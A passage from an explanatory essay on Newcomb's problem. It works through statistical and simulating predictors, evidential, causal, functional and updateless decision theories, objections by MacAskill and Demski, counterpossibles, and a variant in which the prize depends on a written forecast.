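If the predictor forecasts the majority choice in each group, it is right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers and 760 of the 850 two-boxers, so R1 is 0.733 and R2 is 0.894. Neal wants a single figure that applies to both choices, which the predictor can achieve by randomising. If it forecasts one-boxing for everyone in group B and for a random 13.9 per cent of group A, both accuracies are 0.770, the highest equal accuracy possible with these groups. However, the overall share of correct forecasts falls from 87 to 77 per cent.

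At an accuracy of 0.770 EDT clearly favours one box. But the average winnings look different when we separate the two groups:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers' average | $138,500 | $1,000,000 | $770,300 |
| Two-boxers' average | $139,500 | $1,001,000 | $230,700 |

In each group, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers still get much more on average overall, because most of them belong to group B, for whom the predictor always fills the box, while most two-boxers belong to group A. Nobody in group A could have joined group B by taking one box. A causal theorist can therefore accept that one-boxers have the higher average but deny that this is a reason to take one box.

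The predictor still has to estimate the shares w and the rates q. The shares are easy to estimate from a sample of the population. The rates are harder, because people may not do with real money what they say they would do in an imaginary case. Neal's predictor solves this problem by deceiving people. The predictor chooses an accuracy figure, recruits some members of each group, and persuades them that someone with that accuracy has already filled the boxes, perhaps by bribing witnesses to pose as satisfied earlier participants. The recruits' choices provide estimates of q. If those estimates would allow the advertised accuracy, the predictor can stop lying and start making genuine forecasts. If not, the predictor tries a lower figure on new recruits.

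This works well with a few large groups. But twenty yes-or-no facts about each person would define more than a million groups, and counting choices in all of them would take hundreds of millions of recruits. A statistical model that allows only for interactions between pairs of facts would need 231 parameters instead of about two million. The predictor could use the model to sort people into bands by their estimated chance of one-boxing, such as 10 to 20 per cent, and then count the choices of a new sample in each band. These counts would give sound one-boxing rates for the bands even if the model were poor.

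EDT and CDT agree if the participant knows both her group and its p, because the group then screens off her choice from the prediction. She may also suspect that a headache or a clever new argument has made her unpredictable. Neal calculates the effect of a trait that one person in five has and that the predictor ignores. The calculation assumes a published accuracy of 0.7, two groups of equal size, and a participant who starts with no idea how any kind of person chooses. She should expect an accuracy of about 0.56 if she has the trait and about 0.73 if she lacks it. Both are high enough for EDT to recommend one box, so the two theories would still conflict in a case that somebody could arrange.

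### One forecast for everybody

Neal then considers an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. Every participant's opaque box contains the million if most people in the population would take one box, and is empty otherwise. The predictor tells participants that the proportion of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, where R might be 0.8, but doesn't tell them which.

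Like the newcomer in the Cassandra story, a participant who considers herself typical can treat her own choice as evidence of the majority's. Suppose she begins by thinking that the two proportions are equally likely. Her chance of taking one box is R if one-boxers are the majority and 1 − R if they are the minority. Once she has taken one box, her probability that one-boxers are the majority, and so that the box is full, is

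0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R.

By the same reasoning, if she takes both boxes, the probability that the opaque box is empty is also R. EDT therefore gives the same advice as in the standard problem.

But in this population, either everyone gets the million or no one does. Two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so one-boxers can't cite their wealth as proof that they chose well. One-boxers expect to be rich and two-boxers expect to be poor only because each person takes her own choice as a sign of what the majority does.

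An evidentialist can bring back the comparison by pooling several populations. If one-boxers make up 80 per cent of the population in half of a country's towns and 20 per cent in the other half, they average $800,000 nationally and two-boxers average $201,000. Neal concedes a similar point about prisoner's dilemmas, that cooperators may do better on average if players usually meet members of their own group and some groups are more cooperative than others. He replies that a player can't choose her group by cooperating. Likewise, a participant can't move to a richer town by taking one box.

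### A common cause of the choice and the forecast

Neal thinks two-boxing is right in both problems for the same reason that smoking is right in a much-discussed imaginary case. In that case, Susan believes that smoking is harmless but that a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Almost everyone agrees that she should smoke if she enjoys it. Evidentialists can agree by appealing to the tickle defence.

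Neal changes the story so that there is no special taste to notice. Everyone would enjoy smoking, and everyone knows that cigarettes don't cause cancer. The lesion now affects how people reason, so people with it tend to follow a rule like CDT and smoke, while people without it tend to abstain. Susan's decision is her first evidence about the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend that she abstain. Neal compares this to discovering that people who reason well get cancer more often than people who reason badly, in which case it would be strange to try to avoid cancer by reasoning badly.

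Ahmed and Eells had both considered a lesion of this kind and dismissed it. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also cause smoking in people who had never heard of the correlation, and it couldn't do that through their choice between EDT and CDT. Neal replies that we can imagine everyone has heard of the correlation. Eells's objection depended on his assumption that everyone involved is rational, which Neal rejects here too.

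He also discusses a story by the philosopher John Pollock, in which a gene inclines people towards taking one box or two and the predictor forecasts from the gene. One participant gets an unforeseen chance to pay $500 to find out which variant she has. A CDT agent keeps her money, because she will take both boxes whatever the result. Neal thinks that in the lesion case an EDT agent would pay for a test and then smoke regardless of the result. He finds this clearly irrational and sees no reason to judge the gene test differently.

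This argument is weaker against EDT than it first appears. Suppose R is 0.9 and asking for the test is no evidence about the gene. An EDT agent who takes the test will then take both boxes, so her expected payoff is M times her present probability of a full box, plus $1,000, minus the fee. If she is undecided, that probability is 50 per cent, and her expected payoff is $500,500 with the test and $900,000 if she one-boxes without it. She should pay only if she is already about 99.94 per cent sure that she would otherwise take one box. But an undecided EDT agent would refuse the test even if it were free. This is awkward for a different reason, since the information bears directly on her choice. Ahmed's defence is that the test changes the problem. Her act is a symptom of what is in the box only before the test, so it may be rational to choose differently afterwards.

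A real statistical predictor's forecasts would reflect many influences, not a single gene. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their religion, their diet and whether they have read *Peer Gynt* or *The Divine Comedy*. The predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because it uses church membership lists or library records. A participant couldn't identify everything that has influenced both her own thinking and her neighbours'. Neal suspects that this confusion makes one-boxing tempting. He argues that two-boxing would be best whatever the influences were, so it must also be best when she doesn't know what they are.

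An evidentialist can object that this last step repeats the dominance argument. It does, but the argument is more persuasive once we know where the correlation comes from. In this town, a participant who gives up $1,000 gets only evidence that she resembles the people whose boxes are full.

### When the agent may be the simulation

Neal doubts that statistics could ever make a predictor nearly perfect. Someone's choice may depend on whether she remembers something while deliberating, or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. To be right 99.99 per cent of the time, he argues, a predictor would have to scan her brain and simulate her thoughts and surroundings in detail before filling the boxes. No existing technology comes close to this, and quantum physics rules out an exact copy, but he assumes for the sake of argument that a very close copy is possible. He also assumes functionalism,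 the view that a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of, so that the simulation would be conscious.

The participant then can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is the real person, the predictor has already filled the boxes, but if she is the simulation, her choice determines what the predictor will put in the opaque one. The table shows what the real person receives in each case.

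| She is | The other copy takes | If she takes one box | If she takes both | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the real person | one box | M | M + K | −K |
| the real person | both | 0 | K | −K |
| the simulation | one box | M | 0 | M |
| the simulation | both | M + K | K | M |

Two-boxing no longer dominates, so a CDT agent has to consider how likely she is to be each copy. Let c be her credence, or degree of belief, that she is the simulation. Two assumptions simplify the calculation. She holds the other copy's choice fixed, because her own choice doesn't cause it, and both copies want the real person to have as much money as possible. The expected gain from one-boxing is then

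c × M − (1 − c) × K,

which is positive when c > K/(M + K). With the usual prizes the break-even credence is 1/1,001, or just under 0.1 per cent. Neal sets c at one half, and one-boxing is then better by $499,500.

The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in this calculation, but it does affect EDT, because an EDT agent takes her choice as evidence of what the other copy does. Neal calculates that EDT favours one-boxing by $999,000 × R, about twice the CDT figure when the simulation is very good. The two figures are consistent, since two copies who each add $499,500 together add $999,000.

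Errors made after the simulation has finished matter slightly more. Suppose the simulation is excellent, but an assistant gets the box's contents wrong with probability e. A simulated choice then changes the chance of a full box by 1 − 2e, and the break-even credence rises to K/((1 − 2e) × M + K). Even if e is 0.2, the break-even credence is only about 0.17 per cent.

This low threshold is a problem for Neal's advice about statistical predictors, because he assumes that the participant knows which kind of predictor she faces. Suppose she gives a small probability, x, to the predictor having simulated her. If she divides x equally between being the simulation and being the real person, c is x/2, and CDT recommends one-boxing once x is above about 0.2 per cent. A causal theorist who is 99 per cent sure that the predictor uses group statistics, and gives the remaining 1 per cent to a simulation,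 should therefore take one box. Anyone facing the boxes today could reasonably put x far below 0.2 per cent, since nobody can simulate a human mind. A smaller prize would also make the problem less serious, because with M only ten times K, x would have to exceed 18 per cent.

### Several unreliable simulations

Neal considers a predictor who runs three simulations, because any one may be unreliable, and goes with the majority. The real person and the three simulations each use a randomising device that selects one box with probability p. The opaque box is full if at least two of the simulations take one box, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The real person's expected payoff is M times this probability, plus K × (1 − p).

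The best value of p is about 0.99983, which gives an expected payoff of $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always taking one box. Randomising helps because if only one simulation takes both boxes, the other two outvote it, while the real person gains $1,000 whenever her own device selects both. The benefit is larger when the prizes are closer in size. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, the best p would be about 0.983 and the gain about $8.

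A participant in the middle of deciding would also be content with this value of p. She is the real person with probability 1/4 and a simulation with probability 3/4. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). One-boxing is therefore better when

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × M > 1/4 × K,

or p(1 − p) > 1/6,000 with the usual prizes. At the best value of p the two sides are equal, so she has no reason to regret whatever her device selects. Neal concludes that it is a mistake to treat a person and her simulations as one agent who necessarily makes the same choice each time.

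The inequality also fails if p is below about one in 6,000, and this failure is worse for CDT. A CDT agent who is almost certain that all her copies will take both boxes should do so too, because her single vote is very unlikely to change the forecast. The real person then leaves with $1,000. With one simulation, CDT recommends one-boxing whatever the other copy does, but with three it does so only if the agent is at least slightly unsure what her copies will do.

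### Selfish copies and copies that can tell

These results also depend on what a simulated agent wants. The predictor will presumably switch the simulation off soon after the agent chooses, so she will never spend the money. If she cares only about her own future, her choice affects nothing she values. An agent with such aims should therefore decide as if she were the real person, and CDT then recommends taking both boxes.

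Neal doubts that such selfishness is coherent. The simulation's thoughts are almost identical to the real person's, and he argues that someone who cared nothing for a being so similar to her would have no reason to care about her own future self, who will also differ slightly from her. This is unlikely to persuade everyone, since many people care specially about their future selves because they expect to live through what happens to those selves. A simulation that is about to end can't expect to live through the real person's future.

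But the advice to one-box changes only if the simulated agent is extremely selfish. Suppose it values each dollar the real person receives at a fraction a of what the real person would. The expected gain from one-boxing is then c × a × M − (1 − c) × K. If c is one half, this is positive whenever a is greater than one thousandth.

A predictor could instead change the copy's aims on purpose. The copy might reason as the participant does but want only to enjoy itself before the simulation ends. A participant who knew this, and found that she wanted the real person to be rich, could infer that she was not the copy. CDT would then recommend taking both boxes. But to keep the forecast accurate, the predictor would have to infer what the original would do from how the altered copy behaved.

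Neal also mentions a crude simulation in which the copy is conscious but notices inconsistencies in its surroundings. The copy should take one box, and the real person, who notices nothing odd, should take both. She then receives $1,001,000, because the predictor wrongly expected her to take one box. A predictor whose simulations are this easy to recognise can't accurately predict people who reason this way.

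Detection has to be very reliable to have this effect. Suppose a simulation would notice a flaw with probability g and the real person never would. Someone who began by thinking she was equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, and who has noticed no flaw, should now put the odds of being the simulation at 1 − g to 1. CDT recommends one-boxing if these odds are better than K to M, that is, if g is below 99.9 per cent. If g is 90 per cent, one-boxing is better by $90,000 on average.

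### Forecasting without a conscious copy

A predictor may be able to forecast someone's choice without simulating her thoughts, just as a programmer can often tell what a program will output by studying its code without running it. The predictor might know, for example, that a participant has settled on a particular argument and will not abandon it. If most participants were like her, the predictor could be right nearly all the time without simulating anyone. The participant would then know that she was not a simulation, so c would be zero and CDT would recommend taking both boxes. Neal's claim that near-perfect accuracy requires simulation is more convincing for people whose choices depend on incidental details, such as a stray memory or a broken pencil.

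Computer programs raise a related difficulty because a predictor could forecast a program's choice perfectly by running an exact copy on a faster machine. Neal sets such participants aside, partly because he is unsure whether two identical runs would produce two conscious beings or one. His solution for humans already depends on a similar question about consciousness, since he thinks an unconscious simulation should count in the same way as group statistics. If two predictors followed a participant's reasoning equally closely and made equally accurate forecasts, but only the first predictor's model was conscious, CDT would therefore recommend taking one box against the first and both boxes against the second. Neal leaves open whether a model could be too faithful to count as group statistics and still not be conscious. If it could, a CDT agent who was sure she was not the model would take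 both boxes and, if the predictor had followed her reasoning correctly, find the opaque box empty.

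## Policy-level theories: whether the prediction depends on how the agent decides

An agent who follows FDT asks whether the forecast would have been different if her reasoning had led her to the other choice. The answer is yes if the forecast comes from a faithful simulation of her, and may be yes if it comes from a page of notes or a friend's mental picture of her. She doesn't need to know whether the predictor's model of her is conscious. If the predictor looks only at her passport, the answer is no, and FDT recommends taking both boxes however accurate the forecasts are.

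### How FDT and UDT reach a decision

Yudkowsky and Soares treat an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function that maps her beliefs and aims to an act. If two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each "subjunctively depends" on that function, even if neither system affects the other. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case, as when a scribe copies a calculator's display and would have written something else if the display had been different. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

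An FDT agent decides in three steps:

1. She builds a model of her situation, with probabilities and a graph of what depends on what. One variable in the model stands for the output of her own decision procedure, given what she has observed.
2. For each available act, she sets this variable to that act and works out what else would change. Her own behaviour changes, and so does anything else that depends on the same function, such as a forecast based on an accurate model of her. Everything else stays as it was.
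3. She compares the expected values of the resulting scenarios and chooses the act with the highest.

In symbols, she chooses the act a that maximises

E[V | do(F(x) = a)],

where V is the value of the outcome, F(x) is her procedure's output given her observations x, and "do" means setting a variable and recalculating only what depends on it. CDT sets the physical act instead, so the forecast stays fixed. EDT conditions on the act without any "do", so everything correlated with the act changes. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, complain that EDT treats spurious correlations as relevant to the decision, while CDT treats relevant correlations as spurious.

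This gives FDT an answer to the dominance argument, which varies the choice while holding the prediction fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336. Their second argument, which is harder for a causal theorist to dismiss, is that before the prediction a CDT agent would sign a contract binding her to take one box. She would refuse one binding her not to smoke in the lesion case, because signing would not remove the lesion. CDT itself therefore treats predictors and lesions differently if the agent can act early enough.

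UDT ranks plans by the agent's prior beliefs, but those plans can depend on what she learns later. The philosopher MacAskill objected in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, and then discovered that she preferred hummus, would have to choose avocado. Abram Demski, an advocate of these theories, replied in a comment that the plan "choose whichever I turn out to like" does better by her prior beliefs than "always choose avocado".

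The formula above chooses one act for the agent's actual observations. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would prefer a version of FDT that chooses a plan, as UDT does, and that the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents. In the standard Newcomb problem the agent learns nothing between the prediction and her choice, so FDT and UDT agree as long as they use the same account of what the prediction depends on. Demski considers UDT well defined for a game tree with a single player. In a tree for a predictor who uses a genetic test, chance would assign the gene before the player's plan could affect anything, so the best plan would be to take both boxes.

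*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) clarifies how the prediction depends on the agent's decision rule by giving the rule its own variable, which influences both her choice and the prediction. EDT conditions on the choice, CDT intervenes on the choice, and FDT intervenes on the rule. If the predictor examines the rule beforehand, changing the rule would change the prediction through ordinary physical causation. The paper concludes that a version of CDT that chose a rule without updating on observations would take one box, as FDT does, but that other cases, such as a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with the same source code, require FDT's logical notion of dependence.

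*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, quotes an unnamed correspondent with a similar view. The correspondent suggested that existing decision theories aren't wrong but can't correctly formalise problems with very good predictors, and that FDT shows how to do so. On this view, the main task is to draw the graph correctly.

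### A prediction that sometimes ignores the agent

The tracking probability, d, is the probability that the prediction would have differed if the agent's decision procedure had given a different output. Suppose that a prediction that tracks her is always right. When the prediction doesn't track her, something independent of her procedure settles it, and the box is full with probability b. By FDT's reckoning:

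- one-boxing is worth d × M + (1 − d) × b × M;
- two-boxing is worth K + (1 − d) × b × M.

The b term is the same in both lines, so one-boxing gains d × M and costs K. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing when d > K/M, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. This threshold comes from applying FDT's definition to this kind of predictor.

Because b drops out, the predictor can be wrong about nearly all one-boxers without changing FDT's advice. A predictor might model the agent one time in a hundred and otherwise leave the opaque box empty without looking at her. Only 1 per cent of one-boxers would then find the million, but one-boxing would still have an expected value of $10,000, compared with $1,000 for two-boxing.

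If the untracked predictions are coin tosses, the predictor's accuracy is R = d + (1 − d)/2, so d = 2R − 1. The threshold of 0.001 for d then corresponds to an accuracy of 0.5005, which is also EDT's threshold. The two theories also agree for other values of b, the probability that an untracked prediction fills the box. One-boxers find a full box with probability d + (1 − d) × b and two-boxers with probability (1 − d) × b, so the evidential gap is d whatever the value of b.

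They disagree when the untracked predictions match the agent's choice for some other reason. If the predictor's accuracy comes only from a trait that the agent can't choose, d is zero and FDT recommends two-boxing at any R. A predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time about each choice could have any d from 0 to 0.8, if the untracked predictions are no worse than chance.

### Three predictors who are right nine times in ten

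The first predictor is a noisy simulator. It runs a faithful model of the participant's reasoning 80 per cent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, so d is 0.8. The second tests for a gene that inclines people towards one choice or the other. The participant can't choose her genes, so d is 0. The third is a judge of character who talks to each participant for an hour. Nine times in ten she relies on fixed signs such as upbringing and manner, and is right in eight of those nine cases. In the other cases she works through how the participant will reason, and is always right, so d is 0.1.

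All three predictors have an accuracy of 0.9 for both choices. The table shows which choice each theory recommends and how much better that choice is than the other.

| Predictor | d | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy simulator | 0.8 | one box, by $799,000 | both boxes, by $1,000 | one box, by $799,000 |
| Gene test | 0 | one box, by $799,000 | both boxes, by $1,000 | both boxes, by $1,000 |
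| Judge of character | 0.1 | one box, by $799,000 | both boxes, by $1,000 | one box, by $99,000 |

The table shows what EDT advises when nothing the agent knows, such as which gene she has, screens off her choice from the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues note that she could then get the probabilities she needs just by watching similar people face the same problem.

A CDT agent needs to know only that her act won't influence the contents of the boxes and that she isn't the simulation herself. MacDermott and his co-authors describe an experiment that would estimate the effects that matter to her. Researchers randomly assign participants to take one box or two, and the predictor cannot foresee the assignments. With any of these three predictors, full boxes would be equally common among one-boxers and two-boxers, so the two-boxers would average $1,000 more.

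An FDT agent needs an estimate of d, which a different experiment could provide. Before the predictor studies anyone, researchers give a randomly chosen half of the participants a persuasive essay in favour of one-boxing, without the predictor learning who has read it. Suppose 80 per cent of the readers take one box, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Both halves have about the same mix of genes and backgrounds, so a predictor who relied on these would forecast one-boxing equally often in each. The noisy simulator would forecast it for 74 per cent of the readers and 34 per cent of the others. The essay would shift its forecasts by 40 percentage points and the participants' choices by 50, which gives a d of 40/50, or 0.8.

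This experiment can easily show that d is large but is a poor way to show that d is below 0.001. Even if the essay changed every reader's mind, researchers would need about two million people in each half to detect a difference that small when forecasts are evenly divided. If M were only ten times K, the threshold would be 0.1 and about two hundred people in each half would be enough. With the usual prizes, an FDT agent needs to know something about how the predictor works to justify taking both boxes.

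A participant can be quite unsure how the judge of character makes predictions and still have reason to one-box. She might suspect that the judge relies on fixed signs alone and never follows anyone's reasoning, in which case d would be 0. If she gives this a 50 per cent chance, her expected value for d is 0.05, and one-boxing is better by $49,000 on average. She should take both boxes only if she is more than 99 per cent sure that the judge relies on fixed signs alone.

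Information about a particular forecast can also change FDT's advice. Suppose an assistant tells the participant whenever the noisy simulator has tossed a coin, and the simulation shows what she would do if told nothing. Her best plan is to take both boxes if she hears about a coin toss and one box otherwise. This plan has an expected payoff of $900,200, $200 more than always taking one box.

The gene test raises a difficulty for EDT and for the figure of 0.9. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. Similarly, all FDT agents who understood the gene test would take both boxes, whichever gene they had. If the two variants were equally common among them, the test would be right about only half of them, even if it was right about 90 per cent of the public. An EDT agent who knew that everyone like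 her followed EDT would have the same reason to doubt that 0.9 applied to her. The theories therefore disagree in that row of the table only if the participant doesn't know how people like her decide.

### Scottish one-boxers and English two-boxers

MacAskill argues that most real predictors would resemble the gene test more than the simulator. If Scots tended to take one box and the English tended to take both, for example, a predictor could ask only where the participant comes from. Another might know how the participant has behaved in the past, or might have painted the transparent box green because green is her favourite colour and she will struggle to leave it behind. None of these predictors seems to run or represent her decision procedure, so FDT appears to recommend taking both boxes. But MacAskill thinks that the case for one-boxing never depended on the predictor's method. If FDT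 recommends two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, it loses much of its supposed appeal.

His three examples are not equally convincing. Nationality and the green paint leave d at or near zero. But someone's past behaviour may have come from the same procedure, applied to much the same question. If the participant has met the two boxes before and reasoned about them as she does now, a forecast based on her earlier choice could have a high d.

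Demski accepts the verdict on the nationality case but doesn't think it is a problem. He distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, in which the choice is evidence about the prediction, from functional ones, in which the prediction depends on the agent's procedure. A problem can be functional without being evidential, as when both boxes are transparent, so he sees no reason why another problem couldn't be evidential without being functional. He thinks it is far from clear that anyone should take one box against a predictor as crude as one that goes by nationality.

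This position is coherent, but an advocate of FDT who recommends two-boxing here can't defend one-boxing elsewhere just by pointing to one-boxers' wealth. As in Neal's example with two groups, one-boxers would be richer on average even though two-boxers did better within each nationality. Demski also concedes that FDT seems to recommend two-boxing more often than its supporters would like, and hopes that a better account of dependence will correct this.

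Demski suggests one way even the nationality predictor's forecast might depend on the agent's reasoning. Perhaps 10 per cent of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this helps to explain why they take both boxes. If a participant from this group had decided to take one box, the others might have done so too. He adds that a change of 10 per cent might not be enough to alter the forecast.

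With the usual prizes, FDT recommends one-boxing even if the participant's decision has only a small chance of altering the prediction. Suppose that the predictor forecasts whatever most Scots choose, that a tenth of Scots decide exactly as the participant does, and that she has no idea how the other nine-tenths are divided. If every share of one-boxers among the others is equally likely, there is about an 11 per cent chance that her group decides which choice has the majority, and FDT gives one-boxing an expected advantage of about $110,000. The same calculation favours one-boxing as long as more than about one Scot in a thousand shares her procedure. FDT recommends taking both boxes if she knows that the vote is too lopsided for her group to change the majority, or if she resembles other Scots in temperament and not because they share her reasoning. FDT's advice about predictions based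 on group statistics is therefore less settled than either MacAskill or Demski suggests.

### A sudden change of advice

MacAskill's next objection concerns a physical process, S, such as a lesion, that inclines people to take one box and also leads to money being in that box. The link between one-boxing and the money is a mere regularity, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. In a second case, another agent looks at S, sees that it will make the participant a one-boxer, and puts the money in the box. MacAskill expects FDT's supporters to recommend one-boxing here, because the agent is making a prediction, and he finds it arbitrary that the extra step should matter. He also imagines a series of cases in which S gradually becomes more like a predictor, so that at some point a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's recommendation.

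The extra step should not matter by FDT's definition. An agent who only checks for S is using a lesion test, and d is zero whether or not we call the result a prediction. FDT's advice changes only if the agent works out how the participant will reason under the influence of S. Yudkowsky and Soares encourage the misunderstanding when they contrast "predictor-like" with "lesion-like" things, since people can make predictions either way.

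The gradual series is a more serious challenge. Demski replies that any theory based on expected value has tipping points. If one option is worth 0.999 and another 1, a small change can reverse the advice. CDT's advice can also change when the agent's beliefs about causes shift slightly. This is a good reply if d increases gradually along the series. Two-boxing is better by $100 at a d of 0.0009, and one-boxing is better by $100 at 0.0011. The advice changes suddenly between these values, but an agent who makes the worse choice at either one loses only $100 in expectation.

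This reply is weaker if dependence is all or nothing. A single small change to S might then take d from 0 to 0.8, and one-boxing would go from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $799,000 better. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it, which suggests that dependence is a matter of degree. But they describe working out how such dependence is structured as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

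If the agent doesn't know where along the series S starts to represent her reasoning, her average estimate of d will rise gradually even if the true value jumps. She should start taking one box once she thinks there is about a 1 in 800 chance that S has reached that point. This protects her from a sudden change of mind but doesn't explain why a tiny physical difference should matter so much to someone who knows all the facts.

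### Which function a system computes

MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. If the sign has its usual meaning there, the calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it runs the same algorithm as ours in a different notation. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machine itself determines which algorithm it runs. Whether a simulator runs the agent's algorithm would likewise depend on how somebody chose to interpret its outputs, and so would FDT's advice.

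Finding too many systems that match the agent's decision procedure would be as much of a problem as finding too few. On most accounts of computation, a physical system carries out many computations at once. If some part of the American economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's decision procedure, she would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice. Demski calls this indeterminacy a big challenge and agrees that a satisfactory account must not have this result. He argues in defence that other theories also need facts about computation, for instance to decide which systems can suffer, and that probabilities are already partly subjective. He admits that adding more indeterminacy still makes things worse.

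An agent using FDT must also imagine something impossible. If a function outputs "one box" for a certain input, that is a mathematical fact, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336, and the output could not have been different. MacAskill objects that if the sum came out differently, the laws of nature might differ too, and there might be no atoms or boxes. Philosophers call such suppositions "counterpossibles", and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the lack of a satisfactory theory of them is FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. The dispute was still active in the summer of 2026. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), which defends FDT, reports a recent argument by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog that nobody could ever define counterpossibles properly, and leaves the matter to people who know the research better.

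In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues that most people can use FDT without supposing anything impossible. The phrase "my decision procedure" can refer to one fixed function, in which case a different output is impossible. It can also refer to whatever procedure the agent uses, just as "the winner" can refer to whoever wins. On the second reading, the agent imagines only that she used a different procedure, which is possible. Kocurek thinks this is enough for FDT to recommend one-boxing in the standard problem and smoking in the lesion case. The second reading also suits human agents, who rarely know exactly how they decide. The impossible supposition still matters for an agent who is certain of her own procedure, such as an artificial agent that can read its source code. Kocurek believes existing theories of counterpossibles could handle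 those cases, but doesn't claim to have a complete account.

However, the two readings can lead to different advice, so a solution to the problem of impossible suppositions can change what FDT recommends. Suppose the predictor asks only which decision theory the participant follows, and fills the box for followers of FDT. On the fixed-function reading, an FDT agent imagines FDT recommending two boxes while the predictor still sees an FDT agent and fills the box, so she takes both. On Kocurek's reading, she may instead imagine that she would have followed another theory, such as CDT, and answered the predictor differently. The box would then be empty, so she takes only one box.

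### Acting only on correspondences the agent can establish

A July 2026 proposal called pragmatic FDT tries to do without both a definition of "the same algorithm" and a theory of impossible suppositions. The agent uses CDT by default and departs from it only if she finds a correspondence between her decision procedure and something else in the world that she can use to her advantage. She goes through four steps:

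1. She works out what CDT recommends and its expected value.
2. She looks for likely correspondences, in which suitable relabelling makes another system's inputs and outputs match her own.
3. For each correspondence, she finds the plan that would be best if it were real. She then calculates the plan's expected value, allowing for the chance that the correspondence isn't real and the world behaves as CDT assumes.
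4. She follows the best of these plans if it beats the CDT option, and otherwise does what CDT recommends.

The foreign calculator is not a problem for this approach. When the signs are reversed, its answers match those of an ordinary calculator, so the two correspond whatever its makers intended. The American economy would be a problem only if someone found a correspondence with it that an agent could use. People can look for correspondences with existing methods, such as checking whether two machines run the same code, or giving two systems a wide range of inputs and looking for disagreements. They can also test a supposed predictor in randomised trials to make sure that it isn't relying on a gene.

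A pragmatic FDT agent takes both boxes against the predictor who goes by nationality, because her nationality doesn't depend on her decision. A Scot who understands the predictor should do the same and collect $1,001,000, at least until enough Scots do so to change the statistics. Against a simulator, the agent takes one box, because the simulated decision matches hers. But if she can tell whether she is in the simulation, she should take one box if she is simulated and both if she is real, which also yields $1,001,000. As with the detectable copies in Neal's discussion, this plan beats always taking one box only if the simulated agent would recognise that she is simulated more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

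The advice therefore changes twice as the situation becomes more sophisticated, and on this proposal both changes are correct because they reflect what the agent can achieve. When the two cases differ in a way the agent can exploit, this is a reasonable answer to MacAskill's complaint about sudden switches. Giving it means accepting that the switch is real and that where it occurs depends partly on the agent's abilities.

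The proposal's advice about a perceptive human predictor is harder to defend. The agent would like to convey that she will take one box only if the predictor is sharp enough to see this about her. Since people can rarely communicate anything so subtle, she usually takes both boxes, the predictor foresees it and she leaves with $1,000. But the third step of the procedure favours one-boxing. If she expects an empty box when she follows CDT, even a 1 per cent chance that the correspondence is real makes one-boxing worth about $10,000 in expectation. She should take both boxes only if she thinks the chance is below about one in a thousand, and few people could be so sure that a perceptive person had no insight into how they decide.

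The word "likely" in the second step might explain the discrepancy. If it excludes correspondences below some minimum probability, the agent will ignore a 1 per cent chance. But a minimum creates a new and costly jump in the agent's choices. If the minimum is 50 per cent, an agent who puts the chance at 49 per cent will take both boxes and expect about $1,000, when she could expect about $490,000 from taking one. Without a minimum, the agent has to assign probabilities to correspondences that she can't verify, which again raises the question of what makes a correspondence real.

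Pragmatic FDT also makes the right choice depend on how good the agent is at finding correspondences. Two people facing the same simulator could rightly choose differently if only one could establish how it worked. The one who couldn't would fall back on CDT and take both boxes. A faithful simulation would reproduce her failure to understand the simulator, so the predictor would foresee her choice and leave the opaque box empty.

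## Predictors that can forecast only what someone will write or say

In an earlier example, an editor could forecast a columnist's written answer to Newcomb's problem but not which boxes she would take. This skill matters much more if the prize depends on what she writes rather than what she does.

Suppose a predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it expects the columnist to write "one box" on a card, and leaves the box empty if it expects her to write "both boxes". She then writes one of these answers, hands in the card, and takes whichever boxes she likes. The predictor is right about the card with probability R, whichever answer she gives, but has no skill at forecasting what people take. Once we know what she wrote, learning what she takes gives us no further information about the forecast. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of this example, but we can work out what each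 theory recommends from its definition.

### What to write and what to take

If the rules oblige the columnist to do what her card says, writing "one box" is simply a way of taking one box, and she faces the ordinary Newcomb problem. If the card doesn't bind her, she has four possible plans. When R is 0.9, an EDT agent values them as follows:

| Plan | Chance of a full box | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
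| Write "one box", take one | 0.9 | $900,000 |
| Write "one box", take both | 0.9 | $901,000 |
| Write "both boxes", take one | 0.1 | $100,000 |
| Write "both boxes", take both | 0.1 | $101,000 |

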